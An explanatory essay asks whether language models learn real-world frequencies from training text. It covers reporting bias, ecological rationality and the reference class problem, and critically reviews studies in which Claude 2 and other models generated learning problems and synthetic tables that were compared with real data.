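# Do Language Models Learn the Statistics of the World from Text?

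## The world, the text about it and the model trained on the text

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Developers build one by adjusting the program until it predicts well how passages continue in a very large collection of writing, most of it from the Internet. Much of that writing is about a world with regularities: some diseases are more common than others, most people die old, and certain features tend to occur together. Nobody enters these regularities into the program one by one. Researchers can test whether it learns them anyway, because people have measured many of these quantities.

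The share of US adults with diabetes is one such quantity. *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) reports the results of a national survey that ran from August 2021 to August 2023. Survey staff interviewed people at home and tested their blood in mobile examination centres. People counted as having diabetes if a doctor had ever told them they had it or if their blood sugar passed a fixed threshold. By that definition, 15.8% of adults had diabetes. The share was 3.6% among those aged 20 to 39, 17.7% among those aged 40 to 59, and 27.3% among those aged 60 and over.

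The 15.8% figure describes a *marginal distribution*, the distribution of one variable (whether a person has diabetes) in the whole population. The figures for each age group describe *conditional distributions*, the distributions of the same variable within subgroups. A model that answered "15.8%" for every age group would have the marginal distribution exactly right, but would be off by about 12 percentage points for the youngest group and nearly as much for the oldest.

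### Four things to keep apart

Suppose a researcher asks a model what percentage of Americans over 60 have diabetes, and the model answers 15%. That is wrong, but the researcher can't tell from the number alone where the error arose.

The *world distribution* is how often each value of a quantity occurs in reality, as measured by a census, survey, register or instrument. Here it is the survey's 27.3%.

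The *text distribution* is how often each value appears in the model's training text. It can differ a lot from the world distribution. Of the 29.7 million Americans with diagnosed diabetes in 2021, only 352,000 were under 20, according to the CDC's *National Diabetes Statistics Report*, yet a newspaper feature about a child with diabetes is easier to imagine than one about a retired man with the disease.

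The trained model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, but no one can simply look it up there.

A researcher sees an *elicited distribution*, which is the distribution a model produces under a particular method of asking. One method is to ask the model what percentage of Americans over 60 have diabetes. Another is to have it write a thousand short descriptions of Americans over 60 and count how many of the invented people have diabetes. A researcher with access to the model's internal probabilities can also give it the start of a sentence about a patient and read off the probability that the next word is "diabetes". These methods can give different results, and some models can describe a distribution correctly but not draw samples from it. The results also depend on whether the researcher uses a *base model*, trained only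 to predict text, or an *instruction-tuned model*, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions.

Experiments therefore compare the world distribution with an elicited one, and everything about the two stages between them has to be inferred. Text carries information about the world both as individual cases (a patient's story, an obituary), which a reader could in principle tally, and as finished statistics, such as the survey report itself. A model that has stored the sentence with "27.3%" in it will pass a test on that number without having inferred anything from cases. When a test's answers were in the training text, which researchers call *contamination*, recall can be mistaken for inference.

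### What next-word training rewards

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe the training in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words.) After "I wrote a", a good model gives "letter" and "book" high probabilities and "waffle" a low one. The training procedure then compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable after the same opening. It repeats this over an enormous number of passages.

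A little mathematics shows where the process leads. Take one opening. Let p(w) be the share of occasions on which word w follows it in the training text, and q(w) the probability the model assigns to w. Each time w occurs, the model incurs a loss of −log q(w), which is small when q(w) is near 1 and large when q(w) is near 0. The average loss is

L = −Σ p(w) log q(w) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

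The sum of −p(w) log p(w) depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The remaining sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q(w) equals p(w) for every word. The formula does not include the world distribution, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, whether or not those match the world.

A model may learn more than how people write, because the frequencies p(w) depend on the opening. After "The percentage of American adults over 60 with diabetes is", writers mostly continue with survey figures, so a model that matches the text also comes close to the true rate. After "My neighbour, who is 64, has just been told she has", the continuation depends on what people find worth telling about their neighbours. Besides, no real model reaches the minimum. Most long openings occur once or never, so the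 model has to generalise from similar ones, which could move its predictions towards the world distribution or away from it. The derivation gives the direction in which training pushes a model, but it takes experiments to find out how far a given model has moved and what else it has learned.

There is good evidence that the frequency of a piece of text affects models' accuracy even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues predicted this effect from the view that models are statistical systems fitted to Internet text, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% of the time when it was improbable, although the decoding rule was the same. It also did well with a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and poorly with one that moves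 it 12 places. The 13-place version is over a hundred times more common online.

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and were asked to answer without step-by-step reasoning, so the percentages should not be applied to their successors. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for such models, and a better model or prompt could do well on both the harder and the easier ones. They also set instruction tuning aside, conjecturing that the much longer phase of next-word prediction shapes a model more. That omission may be harmless for ciphers, but it matters more for a question like "how common is diabetes?", because further training on what people want to hear from an assistant could plausibly change the numbers a model gives.

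### Reporting rates

If training pulls a model towards the text distribution, a great deal depends on how far text and world lie apart. A simple relation describes the gap:

text frequency of a value ∝ world frequency of the value × reporting rate

The reporting rate is how often writers mention the value when it occurs. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get shares, one divides each product by the sum of all the products. In an invented example, 95 of 100 sheep are white and 5 are black. Writers who mention a sheep hardly ever state its color if it is white, but they often do if it is black.

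| Colour | Sheep | Reporting rate | Mentions of the colour | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 95 | 2% | 1.9 | 39% |
| Black | 5 | 60% | 3.0 | 61% |

About 61% of the colour mentions are "black", even though the flock is 95% white and no writer has lied. White outnumbers black by 19 to 1 in the flock, but writers are 30 times as likely to mention the colour when it is black. Mentions of black therefore outnumber mentions of white by 30 to 19.

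With the same numbers, in sentences where a colour word comes before "sheep", a model that assigns 61% to "black" and 39% to "white" has an average loss of 0.67 (in natural logarithms). A model that assigns the true shares of the flock, 5% and 95%, has an average loss of 1.85. Next-word training lowers this loss, so training on such writing would move the second model away from the true shares.

Writers tend to leave out the ordinary and mention the unusual, which is usually called *reporting bias*. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) attributes this to efficient and cooperative communication. People share most of their knowledge of the world, so spelling out the trivial would waste the reader's time. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) derives the bias from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is roughly to say as much as the listener needs and no more. It also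 found that writers name a colour less often for objects that have only one typical colour.

Only differences between reporting rates distort the proportions in the text. A rate that is low but equal for all values cancels out. If the rates were known, dividing by them would undo the distortion (1.9 / 0.02 gives back the 95 white sheep). They seldom are, because unreported white sheep leave no trace to count.

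The relation covers only mentions of things that happened, but much of what people write is fiction, error or hypothesis. Unicorns, for example, are mentioned often even though their frequency in the world is zero. The "rate" is also better read as an average number of mentions per occurrence, which can exceed one because thousands of writers may retell a single event.

A large body of text also contains evidence about the colour of sheep beyond the colour words next to "sheep". People write about wool, compare clouds to flocks, and use "black sheep" for the odd one out in a family, which makes sense only if most sheep are some other colour. A model that combined such hints could judge the colour of sheep more accurately than one that only counted mentions. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, concluded that the very large models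 of that year partly overcame reporting bias about the typical colours of objects.

### Minds and their environments

Psychologists were asking how well the mind fits its surroundings long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for the present question comes from their work. Todd and Gigerenzer (2007), in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, trace the idea back to Darwin. In the twentieth century, Egon Brunswik urged psychologists to study the texture of natural environments and the cues people use to make inferences about them. Roger Shepard described the mind as a mirror of lasting features of the world, such as the cycle of day and night. Herbert Simon compared the structure of the task environment and the computational capabilities of the actor to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because studying only one of them can't explain behavior.

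John Anderson's *rational analysis* turned this attitude into a method. Before asking how a mind works internally, the researcher specifies the problem it solves: its goal, its environment and its computational limits. Todd and Gigerenzer call their own programme *ecological rationality*, the view that a way of deciding is good when it fits the structure of the environment in which people use it. In *Bounding rationality to the world*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) argue that a strategy is rational or irrational only relative to an environment.

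Their best-known example is the recognition heuristic, the rule that if you recognise only one of two things, you should bet that it is the bigger or more successful one. For the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, predictions based on how widely tennis novices recognised the players were right 72% of the time, against 69% for the ratings of the tournament's experts. The rule works where people talk more about big things than about small ones, because the reporting rate then rises with the quantity one wants to know. Unequal reporting can be informative in such cases, but it can mislead where talk has another cause. Most people have heard of Chernobyl for reasons unrelated to its population, and few people rely on name recognition when they know a city is famous for some such reason.

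People seem to learn frequencies from everyday experience. *Implicit Statistical Learning in Real-World Environments Leads to Ecologically Rational Decision Making* first established that healthful kinds of food are more often organic than unhealthful kinds. It then found that consumers had accurate impressions of how healthful many food categories were and how often they were organic, and that consumers took "organic" as a sign of healthfulness where the statistics justified it.

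McCoy and colleagues apply each part of Anderson's scheme to language models. The goal becomes the training task (predicting the next word), the environment becomes the training distribution (Internet text), and the computational limits become those of the model's architecture. On this view, a model that fills the gap in "the ___ sheep" with "black" is well adapted to its environment, but its prediction would mislead someone who used it to estimate how many sheep in a flock are black.

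Research in the same tradition shows that the way test questions are chosen can affect the result. Psychologists had long reported that people are overconfident in their answers to general-knowledge questions. In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting showed that this effect disappeared when they drew the questions at random from a defined environment instead of selecting them. Todd and Gigerenzer report that a later review of more than a hundred studies confirmed this. The original question sets lacked *ecological validity*, meaning that they did not have the statistical properties of the situations people meet in life. A set of questions chosen because a language model is likely to get them wrong would have the same defect, and so would a set drawn from whatever facts are easiest to look up.

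### Is there a true distribution to match?

A *prior* is what a person or model expects about a quantity before seeing data about a particular case. For example, a doctor might think, before any blood test, that a new 65-year-old patient has a 29% chance of diabetes. Many cognitive scientists think inference is best when priors match the statistics of the environment, and language model researchers mostly adopt this view without comment.

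*What Are the "True" Statistics of the Environment?* (2017), by the cognitive scientist Jacob Feldman, disputes the idea that the environment has "true" statistics. The Bayesian tradition treats probability as a degree of belief, not a property of the world, so it has no role for a "true prior." Feldman's argument does not depend on this view. Even if true probabilities exist, observers who condition on different information will arrive at different estimates, and no general procedure can determine which of them is right.

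In the diabetes survey, the rate is 18.0% for men, 17.7% for people aged 40 to 59, 10.7% for adults with at least a bachelor's degree and 24.2% for adults with obesity. A 45-year-old man with a university degree and obesity belongs to all four groups. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A frequency is always relative to a class, and every individual belongs to many classes. Looking only at people who share all four traits postpones the problem, because one could go on to add his county (the CDC's estimates of diagnosed diabetes by county range from 4.4% to 17.9%), his family history and his diet, until the class contains only him and the rate is either 0% or 100%.

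Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, offer a partial solution. They separate the problem of finding a single person's probability, which statistics cannot solve, from the problem of making predictions for many people at once, which they argue statistical tools can greatly reduce.

The question "How likely is this man to have diabetes?" may have no unique answer, but a test of a language model can ask about a specified population that has been measured. For example, it can ask what share of American adults aged 65 or over had diabetes in 2017–2020, counting undiagnosed cases. The CDC's estimate is 29.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26.4% to 32.1%. The figure changes with the description: it drops to 24.4% without the undiagnosed cases, and the American Diabetes Association's *Statistics About Diabetes* gives 28.8% using data from 2023. If a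 researcher asks only about "older people" and scores the reply against one of these figures, the score partly measures how the model interpreted the question.

Vision researchers have compared what people expect to see with measurements of the world, though some expectations are harder to check than others. When people judge the orientation of blurry or uncertain lines, they lean towards the horizontal and the vertical. According to *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, researchers worked out the prior that would produce this lean and found that it matched the orientations of edges measured in a collection of photographs. People also seem to expect slow movement, but that is hard to check against the world, because the speed of an image across the retina depends on how the body, head and eyes are moving as well as on the scene.

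Once we name the population, we can check whether a model's expectation is accurate for that population, but not whether the model should use it in a given case. Feldman (2013) also argues that a good prior should be more spread out than the data, because an observer who copies past frequencies exactly will do badly if the environment shifts or the past was an unrepresentative sample. In *Examining the relationship between environmental distributions and belief*, Leon Villagra, Castillo and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's beliefs are spread out in this way. They asked 120 participants to say aloud random examples of everyday quantities, such as the lengths of films, and compared the results with real data. In six of eight domains, the participants' distributions were more spread out than reality. A model whose expectations are somewhat too broad may therefore have learned badly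 or may be hedging as people do, and we can't tell which from a measure of mismatch alone.

### Measuring the match

The measure of mismatch used most often below is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In the sheep example, the flock is 95% white and 5% black, while the colour mentions are 39% white and 61% black. Each colour differs by 56 percentage points, so the distance is half of 0.56 + 0.56, or 0.56. This is also the share of mentions that would have to change colour for the text to match the flock.

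*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things to which she gives a 70% chance turn out true. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't show whether a model captures differences between groups. The earlier model that gives every American adult a 15.8% probability of having diabetes is perfectly calibrated, because 15.8% of them do have it, even though it gives students and pensioners the same probability. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the model's conditional distributions with the population's for each age group.

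## Learning problems written by a language model, compared with real datasets

In a table of patients' age, weight and diabetes status, the columns are related because older and heavier people have diabetes more often. To test whether a language model has learned such relations, researchers can have it write tables and compare them with tables of real measurements. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) did this with Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*. They concluded that training on human text had let language models capture "certain key ecological features".

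Jagadish and colleagues were mainly interested in people. According to the ecological rationality programme, the human mind fits the problems people meet in life. If so, a learning program fitted to the same problems should learn much as people do. Building such a program takes thousands of realistic problems, and the available collections of real datasets were too small, so the researchers used problems written by Claude 2. Their argument therefore depends on how closely those problems resemble real ones.

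### How Claude 2 wrote the problems

In a category-learning experiment, a participant sees objects one at a time, guesses which of two categories each belongs to, and then learns the right answer. Jagadish and colleagues had Claude 2 invent such experiments in two stages. The first prompt introduced its writer as a psychologist and asked for the names of three features and two real-world categories, for 250 experiments at once. One reply named sodium, fat and protein as features, with "healthy" and "unhealthy" as categories. The second prompt gave these names back to the model and asked for a list of 100 examples, each with three numbers and a category that "should be predictable from the feature values". In a conference talk, Jagadish and colleagues showed four of the resulting examples:

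| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | healthy | unhealthy | unhealthy | healthy |
| Sodium | 250 | 220 | 320 | 145 |
| Fat | 15 | 17 | 26 | 11 |
| Protein | 20 | 22 | 31 | 20 |

The researchers supplied no data of their own. They repeated the procedure with four and six features, and the three resulting sets contained 11,518, 8,950 and 12,911 problems. Many of the problems were about food, music or vehicles.

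Nobody can check these examples against a survey of food, because they have no units, they do not refer to particular foods, and "healthy" is a judgement that no instrument measures. Jagadish and colleagues instead compared general properties of whole collections, such as how strongly features tend to correlate. Correlations do not depend on units, and they rescaled the feature values to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. If Claude 2 had made every sodium value ten times too high, neither result would have changed.

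### Four statistics

The real problems came from OpenML-CC18, a curated collection of datasets that machine learning researchers use to test classification programs. Jagadish and colleagues kept the 28 problems that had two categories and no missing values, and reduced each to four features. For contrast, they generated synthetic problems by drawing the features at random and independently of each other, giving each feature a random weight, and assigning the category according to whether the weighted sum was above or below a threshold.

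The *learning curve* shows how accuracy grows with the number of examples. Jagadish and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into the probability of a category. Its accuracy levelled off at around 75% on Claude 2's problems and the real ones, and at almost 100% on the synthetic ones.

For *feature correlation*, they computed Pearson's coefficient for every pair of features in a problem. The coefficient is 1 when two features rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises. (In the four examples above, it is 0.92 for sodium and fat, though four are far too few to rely on.)

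*Sparsity* is the degree to which only a few features matter. To measure it, they took the weights from the logistic regression and computed their Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d Σᵢ wᵢ)

Here d is the number of features and wᵢ is the absolute value of the weight on feature i. Four equal weights give G = 0. If one weight is 1 and the other three are 0, the double sum is 6 and the denominator is 8, so G = 0.75, the highest value possible with four features.

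*Linearity* is about the boundary between the categories. Jagadish and colleagues fitted each problem twice, once with the plain features and once with their squares and products added, which allows a curved boundary. They scored both fits with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so that lower is better. They then converted the scores into an approximate probability that the straight boundary is the better explanation:

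p(linear | data) ≈ exp(−½ BIC_linear) / [exp(−½ BIC_linear) + exp(−½ BIC_curved)]

| Statistic | Synthetic | Written by Claude 2 | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy reached | nearly 100% | about 75% | about 75% |
| Mean feature correlation | 0 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Mean Gini coefficient | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Linearity | all linear | mostly linear | mostly linear |

### How close is the match?

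Jagadish and colleagues describe the generated and real statistics as matching, but their significance tests did not compare them directly. The tests show that both the generated and the real problems have more correlation and more sparsity than the synthetic ones. That could be true even if the generated and real problems were very different.

On average, Claude 2's problems fall about halfway between the synthetic and real ones. Their average correlation is 0.11 from the synthetic average toward the real one, or 52% of the 0.21 gap. For sparsity, the distance is 0.06, or 46% of the 0.13 gap. The paper gives each average with a margin of 0.01 or 0.02. These margins appear to be standard errors, because treating them that way roughly reproduces the published test results. If so, the generated and real averages are between four and five standard errors apart on both measures, and Claude 2's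 problems differ from real ones about as clearly as they differ from synthetic ones.

Jagadish and colleagues compare generated problems directly with real ones only in an appendix, where the result is more favourable. They drew a histogram of each statistic for each collection of problems and computed its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the histogram for the real problems. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical. For Claude 2's problems it was 0.27 for correlation, 0.23 for sparsity, 0.02 for linearity and 0.04 for feature values. For the synthetic problems it was 7.8, 2.8, 2.5 and 1.7, in the same order.

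By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their divergence (in natural logarithms). These figures therefore limit the distance to 0.10 for linearity and 0.14 for feature values, so the generated and real distributions are close on both. For correlation and sparsity, the limits are 0.37 and 0.34, so up to about a third of each histogram could be in the wrong place.

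The synthetic problems were also a weak baseline. Their features are uncorrelated because the computer drew them independently. The problems are linear by design and almost perfectly predictable because the formula adds no noise. Any process that produced messy, related numbers would look more realistic. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a hand-written program that generates random tables without a language model. Its tables had a mean absolute correlation of 0.140, against 0.272 in 11 real datasets, again about half. The measure and the datasets differ from those in the Claude 2 study, but the result suggests that a program can produce correlations about half as strong as real ones without any training on text.

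A deeper limitation is that the statistics pool all problems together. Suppose Claude 2 had swapped the real correlation between sodium and fat with the one between rainfall and crop yield. Both tables would be wrong, but the histogram of correlations would not change. The comparison can therefore show that the model writes data with realistic overall statistics, but not that it has learned how particular variables are related.

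### Which real world?

The real datasets also depend on people's choices. According to the conference talk by Jagadish and colleagues, OpenML-CC18 excludes datasets that a single feature or a simple decision tree can predict, which removes some of the easiest and sparsest problems. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) report that they picked the four features of each real dataset with a statistical test that favours features whose averages differ between the two categories. Features that correlate with the same category tend to correlate with each other, so this choice probably raised the correlation between features, which was 0.21. The test also favours features that help a straight boundary separate the categories. A random choice of features might have produced a lower correlation, closer to Claude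 2's 0.11, and a different share of linear problems.

The two collections also cover different subjects. Of the 23 OpenML-CC18 problems that Jagadish and colleagues later used as a benchmark, five are about predicting software defects, and others concern spam, phishing websites, credit and forged banknotes. Few people learn such categories in daily life, and hardly any of the problems resemble Claude 2's, which involve categories such as jazz, sedans and healthy food. Gigerenzer's work on overconfidence showed how much can depend on whether a set of questions is a fair sample of an environment. Neither collection is a sample of the problems people meet, so even a perfect match between them would not establish the ecological validity of either.

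The choice of model mattered too. GPT-4 did badly in preliminary tests, though many would have expected it to know at least as much about food as Claude 2. It mostly ran code that drew numbers uniformly from a range and assigned categories by arbitrary rules, such as whether the sum of two features exceeded the third. The statistics of its problems resembled those of the synthetic set. These results are little evidence of what GPT-4 had learned from text, because the numbers came from a random number generator. They do show how much an elicited distribution can depend on how a model produces its answer. A test of a newer model, which may be even readier to write code, would have to control whether it does.

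The closest thing to a replication with a newer model is a remark in the 2025 paper that Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, produced datasets for decision-making experiments "whose quality matched those produced by" Claude 2. The remark includes no figures, and the researchers had no real data to compare for this type of problem.

### From categories to curves and choices

In 2025, Jagadish and colleagues extended the method to function learning, in which people learn how one number depends on another. Claude 2 again proposed the variables first, such as calorie intake and weight, and then wrote 20 pairs of values, such as 2,300 with 152. The researchers fitted four kinds of curve to each of about 10,000 such problems and classified it by the curve with the best BIC. About 75% of the problems were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. Most of the linear ones sloped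 upwards.

They applied the same procedure to 60 real regression datasets, split into pieces of 25 points, and described the two sets of shares as similar. The paper shows the real shares only in a chart, without numbers or a measure of the distance between the two sets.

Two steps in the procedure increase the share of relationships classified as linear. First, the procedure penalizes extra parameters, and the exponential and periodic curves have three while a straight line has two. With 20 points, a curve must reduce the squared error by about 14% to be chosen over a line, so a short, noisy series will often count as linear whatever produced it. Second, for each real dataset, the researchers kept only the input with the strongest score on a test of linear association. If the target had a U-shaped relationship with one input and a linear relationship with another, the dataset would probably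 have entered the comparison as linear.

The third type of problem was decision making, where a participant sees two options with several numerical attributes and chooses the one that will score higher on a hidden quantity. Psychologists disagree about whether people weigh all the attributes, count them equally or rely on the best one. Claude 2 wrote three sets of problems, each with roughly 7,000 or more. The prompt for one set specified attributes in order of importance, the prompt for another specified attributes that increase the hidden quantity, and the prompt for the last specified neither.

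The researchers checked that the prompts had worked, but did not compare these generated problems with real datasets. The first attribute was the most important in 51.8% of problems when Claude 2 was told to rank the attributes, and in 43.8% when it was not. The share of attributes that rose with the target was 92% when Claude 2 was told to make them do so, and 79% otherwise. The 79% is the most interesting of these numbers, because Claude 2 produced it without that instruction. Without real datasets for comparison, we cannot tell whether it reflects the world or the way people name the things they measure. For example, a writer who expects practice to help will write "hours of practice" and hardly ever "hours not practised".

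Jagadish and colleagues say openly that they compare their generated problems with a real dataset where they have a reasonable one, and otherwise with statistics "expected or predicted by prior work". The second kind of comparison can be circular, depending on where the expectation came from. Suppose psychologists expect everyday relations to be mostly straight and rising because participants in experiments behave as if they were. A generated collection full of rising lines then counts as realistic. A network trained on it learns rising lines most easily, and its resemblance to the participants seems to confirm that people are adapted to their environment, even though nobody has measured that environment.

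The 60 real datasets partly protect the function-learning results from this objection. The decision-making results lack this protection, but some of them do not need it. A researcher may deliberately use training problems with ranked attributes to find out how they change a learner's strategy. That experiment is sound, but it does not show how often attributes are ranked in the world.

The wording of the prompts may introduce another circularity. Each prompt begins with a psychologist who wants to run a learning experiment, and Claude 2's training text very probably included descriptions of such experiments. The model may have imitated the problems psychologists tend to set, which would make a fit to psychologists' data less surprising.

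### Small networks trained on the generated problems

For the second line of evidence, Jagadish and colleagues trained small neural networks on Claude 2's problems. They used *meta-learning*, which means training a network on many different problems so that it becomes good at learning new ones. They call the result *ecologically rational meta-learned inference*, or ERMI.

The network receives a problem one example at a time. At step t, it sees the features xₜ of the new example together with all earlier examples and their correct categories, and it assigns a probability to each possible category yₜ. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to maximise

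E [ Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x₁, …, xₜ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

where E is the average over the training problems. This is the same kind of objective as next-word prediction, with categories in place of words. After 500,000 rounds, the researchers froze the parameters. From then on, the network could improve within a problem only by using the examples it had just seen.

A network gets the best possible score by making the same predictions as an ideal statistician who knows how often each kind of problem occurs in the training set, so the training set acts as the network's prior. If two networks have the same design and training procedure but different training problems, any difference in how they learn must come from the problems or from chance. Jagadish and colleagues made this kind of comparison between ERMI and a network trained on the linear synthetic problems.

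One test was a classic experiment that Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published in 1961. Participants sort eight objects that differ in shape, size and colour into two categories, under one of six types of rule. In type 1, a single feature decides, for example colour. In type 2, a combination of two features decides, as when black triangles and white squares belong together. Types 3 to 5 combine a rule with exceptions, and type 6 requires participants to memorise every object. These are the average error rates from a later replication with people and from the two networks:

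| Rule | People | ERMI | Network trained on synthetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Type 2 | 5.7% | 8.9% | 40.9% |
| Type 3 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 24.0% |
| Type 4 | 11.2% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| Type 5 | 12.1% | 8.9% | 28.8% |
| Type 6 | 20.5% | 11.7% | 42.0% |

In the paper, the squared error between ERMI's learning curves and people's was 0.03, compared with 0.26 for the other network. The researchers had first set the randomness of each network's responses to the level that brought it closest to people.

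ERMI is clearly the better of the two models, but the table also shows a mismatch with people, who find type 2 much easier than types 3 to 5. ERMI makes about as many errors on type 2 as on those types, or slightly more. The 2025 paper nevertheless says the order of difficulty is the same for ERMI as for people. When the researchers gave the task directly to Claude 2, they treated its greater difficulty with type 2 than with types 3, 4 and 5 as a flaw. Yet in their results for that version of the experiment, the order of difficulty across the six types is exactly the same for ERMI as for Claude 2. ERMI's error rates are closer to the human ones mainly because Claude 2 learned the rules faster and made far fewer errors than people.

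Jagadish and colleagues also tried to predict individual choices. In data from 96 adults who learned rules of types 1 to 4, they estimated that ERMI was the best of eight models for 43% of people. A model that John Anderson built by hand in 1991 was best for 41%, though the comparison slightly favoured it by ignoring three parameters that came from an earlier study. In another experiment, with nonsense words, ERMI was best for the largest share of people, 32%, against 24% for an older model that compares each new object with remembered ones.

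The 2025 paper covers 15 experiments, and ERMI generally predicts people's behavior better than competing models do. In one experiment, 177 participants drew curves through scatter plots. ERMI's mean squared distance from the drawn curves was 0.017 within the range of the points and 0.022 beyond it. For a network trained on a prior that psychologists had written by hand, the distances were 0.026 and 0.042. In two decision-making experiments, ERMI was the best model for an estimated 73% and 63% of participants.

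### Why resemblance to people is indirect evidence

These results support the claim that Claude 2 learned the statistics of the world only if people have learned them too, which is what the experiments set out to test. People may have mistaken expectations about the world, and language models train on text that people write. If most people wrongly believed that the relationship between effort and reward is linear, they would write accordingly, Claude 2 would generate linear relationships, and a network trained on them would closely match people even though the real relationship is not linear.

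The synthetic problems are a weak comparison here too, because they contain only straight boundaries. No straight boundary can capture the rules of types 2 and 6, and the network trained on these problems does little better than guessing on them, with error rates of 41% and 42%. A fair number of Claude 2's problems have curved boundaries. Much of ERMI's advantage could come from that variety, whether or not the curves resemble real ones.

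Jagadish and colleagues also included a second synthetic set, generated by random neural networks, that was supposed to have curved boundaries. But the weights in those networks were so small that the boundaries were probably almost straight. On the linearity statistic, this set was exactly as far from real data as the fully linear one. A fairer comparison would use a synthetic set with noise, correlated features and strongly curved boundaries in realistic proportions. If ERMI still did better, its advantage would have to come from something subtler that Claude 2 had learned from text. The 2025 paper proposes varying the properties of the generated problems one at a time to see which ones matter.

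### A benchmark without people

Jagadish and colleagues also tested ERMI on real data, which gives more direct evidence about the world. They took 23 datasets from OpenML-CC18, reduced each to four features, gave ERMI 30 labeled examples and had it classify 70 more. With so few examples, a learner depends heavily on its prior, so a prior that fits real data should help. ERMI classified 70.95% correctly. TabPFN, a much larger network trained on millions of synthetic tables, reached 70.51%, and XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, 70.17%.

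ERMI's lead over TabPFN is only 0.44 percentage points, less than the standard error of either figure, although the paper describes this as state-of-the-art performance. The comparison with networks of ERMI's own size is more informative. ERMI's lead was 3.5% over the one trained on synthetic problems from random neural networks and 10% over the one trained on linear problems. So Claude 2's problems contain something that helps with real data and that these two synthetic sets lack. TabPFN reached about the same accuracy as ERMI without any text, although it needed 64 times as many parameters and far more training problems.

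Since then, the field has moved on to training on real tables. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) reports that a later version of TabPFN improved on 29 small datasets after further training on real tables, so even elaborate synthetic tables lacked something that real ones have. Collections of real tables are now large enough to train networks from scratch, which removes the obstacle that led Jagadish and colleagues to use Claude 2. Researchers could now run a sharper experiment by training one small network on real problems and an identical one on problems written by a language model, then testing both on real datasets that neither has seen. The difference in performance would measure how much the language model's problems lack.

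### Do particular columns go together as they should?

The pooled statistics don't show whether a model has learned that sodium correlates with fat. An earlier study, *Can Deep Neural Networks Predict Data Correlations from Column Names?* (Trummer, 2021), tested this kind of knowledge more directly. It used language models of the time to predict whether two columns correlate from their names alone, using around 120,000 pairs of columns from about 4,000 datasets. Accuracy was high in many settings and reached 95% when the names were long, so column names contain a good deal of information about correlations. But the models had been trained on examples of correlated and uncorrelated columns, so their accuracy reflects both what they had learned from text and what they learned from the examples.

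Most research on model-written tables has a practical aim and doesn't test whether models learn the world's statistics from text. *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-Learning-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) notes that the dominant approach is to generate extra rows for an existing real dataset. A model given the real rows can copy their correlations.

*Generative adversarial networks vs large language models* (Barr, Rozman and Guo, 2025) reports that GPT-4o generated tables of flower, fish and house-price data whose correlations closely followed the real ones. The prompts listed the averages, the ranges and nearly all the important correlations, and replaced the column names with labels such as X1 and X2 so that the model could not draw on what it had learned about these subjects. The study therefore measures how well GPT-4o follows a specification, rather than what it has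 learned. A test of what a model has learned would include the real column names in the prompt and leave out the statistics.

Lin, Yu and Lee (2025), in *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, came nearer to this with OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. They had it write 1,000 intensive-care patient records with 83 features each, and compared these with a database of over 200,000 real admissions to American hospitals. They tried four methods. In the simplest, o1 saw one example file of real data and received no further instructions. The others added explicit rules, had o1 take the previous features into account when generating each new one, or had it write separate records for each sex and ethnic group.

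Lin and colleagues measured the distributions of single features and the relations between features separately. The average divergence between generated and real distributions was 0.58, 0.52, 0.31 and 0.30 for the four methods, so the single features became more realistic with each method. To test the relations, they trained a program on each method's generated records to predict which patients die, then applied it to real patients. They scored it by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen patient who died as more at risk than one who survived, which is 0.5 for guessing. The four scores were 0.54, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.51, so the two methods with the most realistic single features produced predictions no better than guessing.

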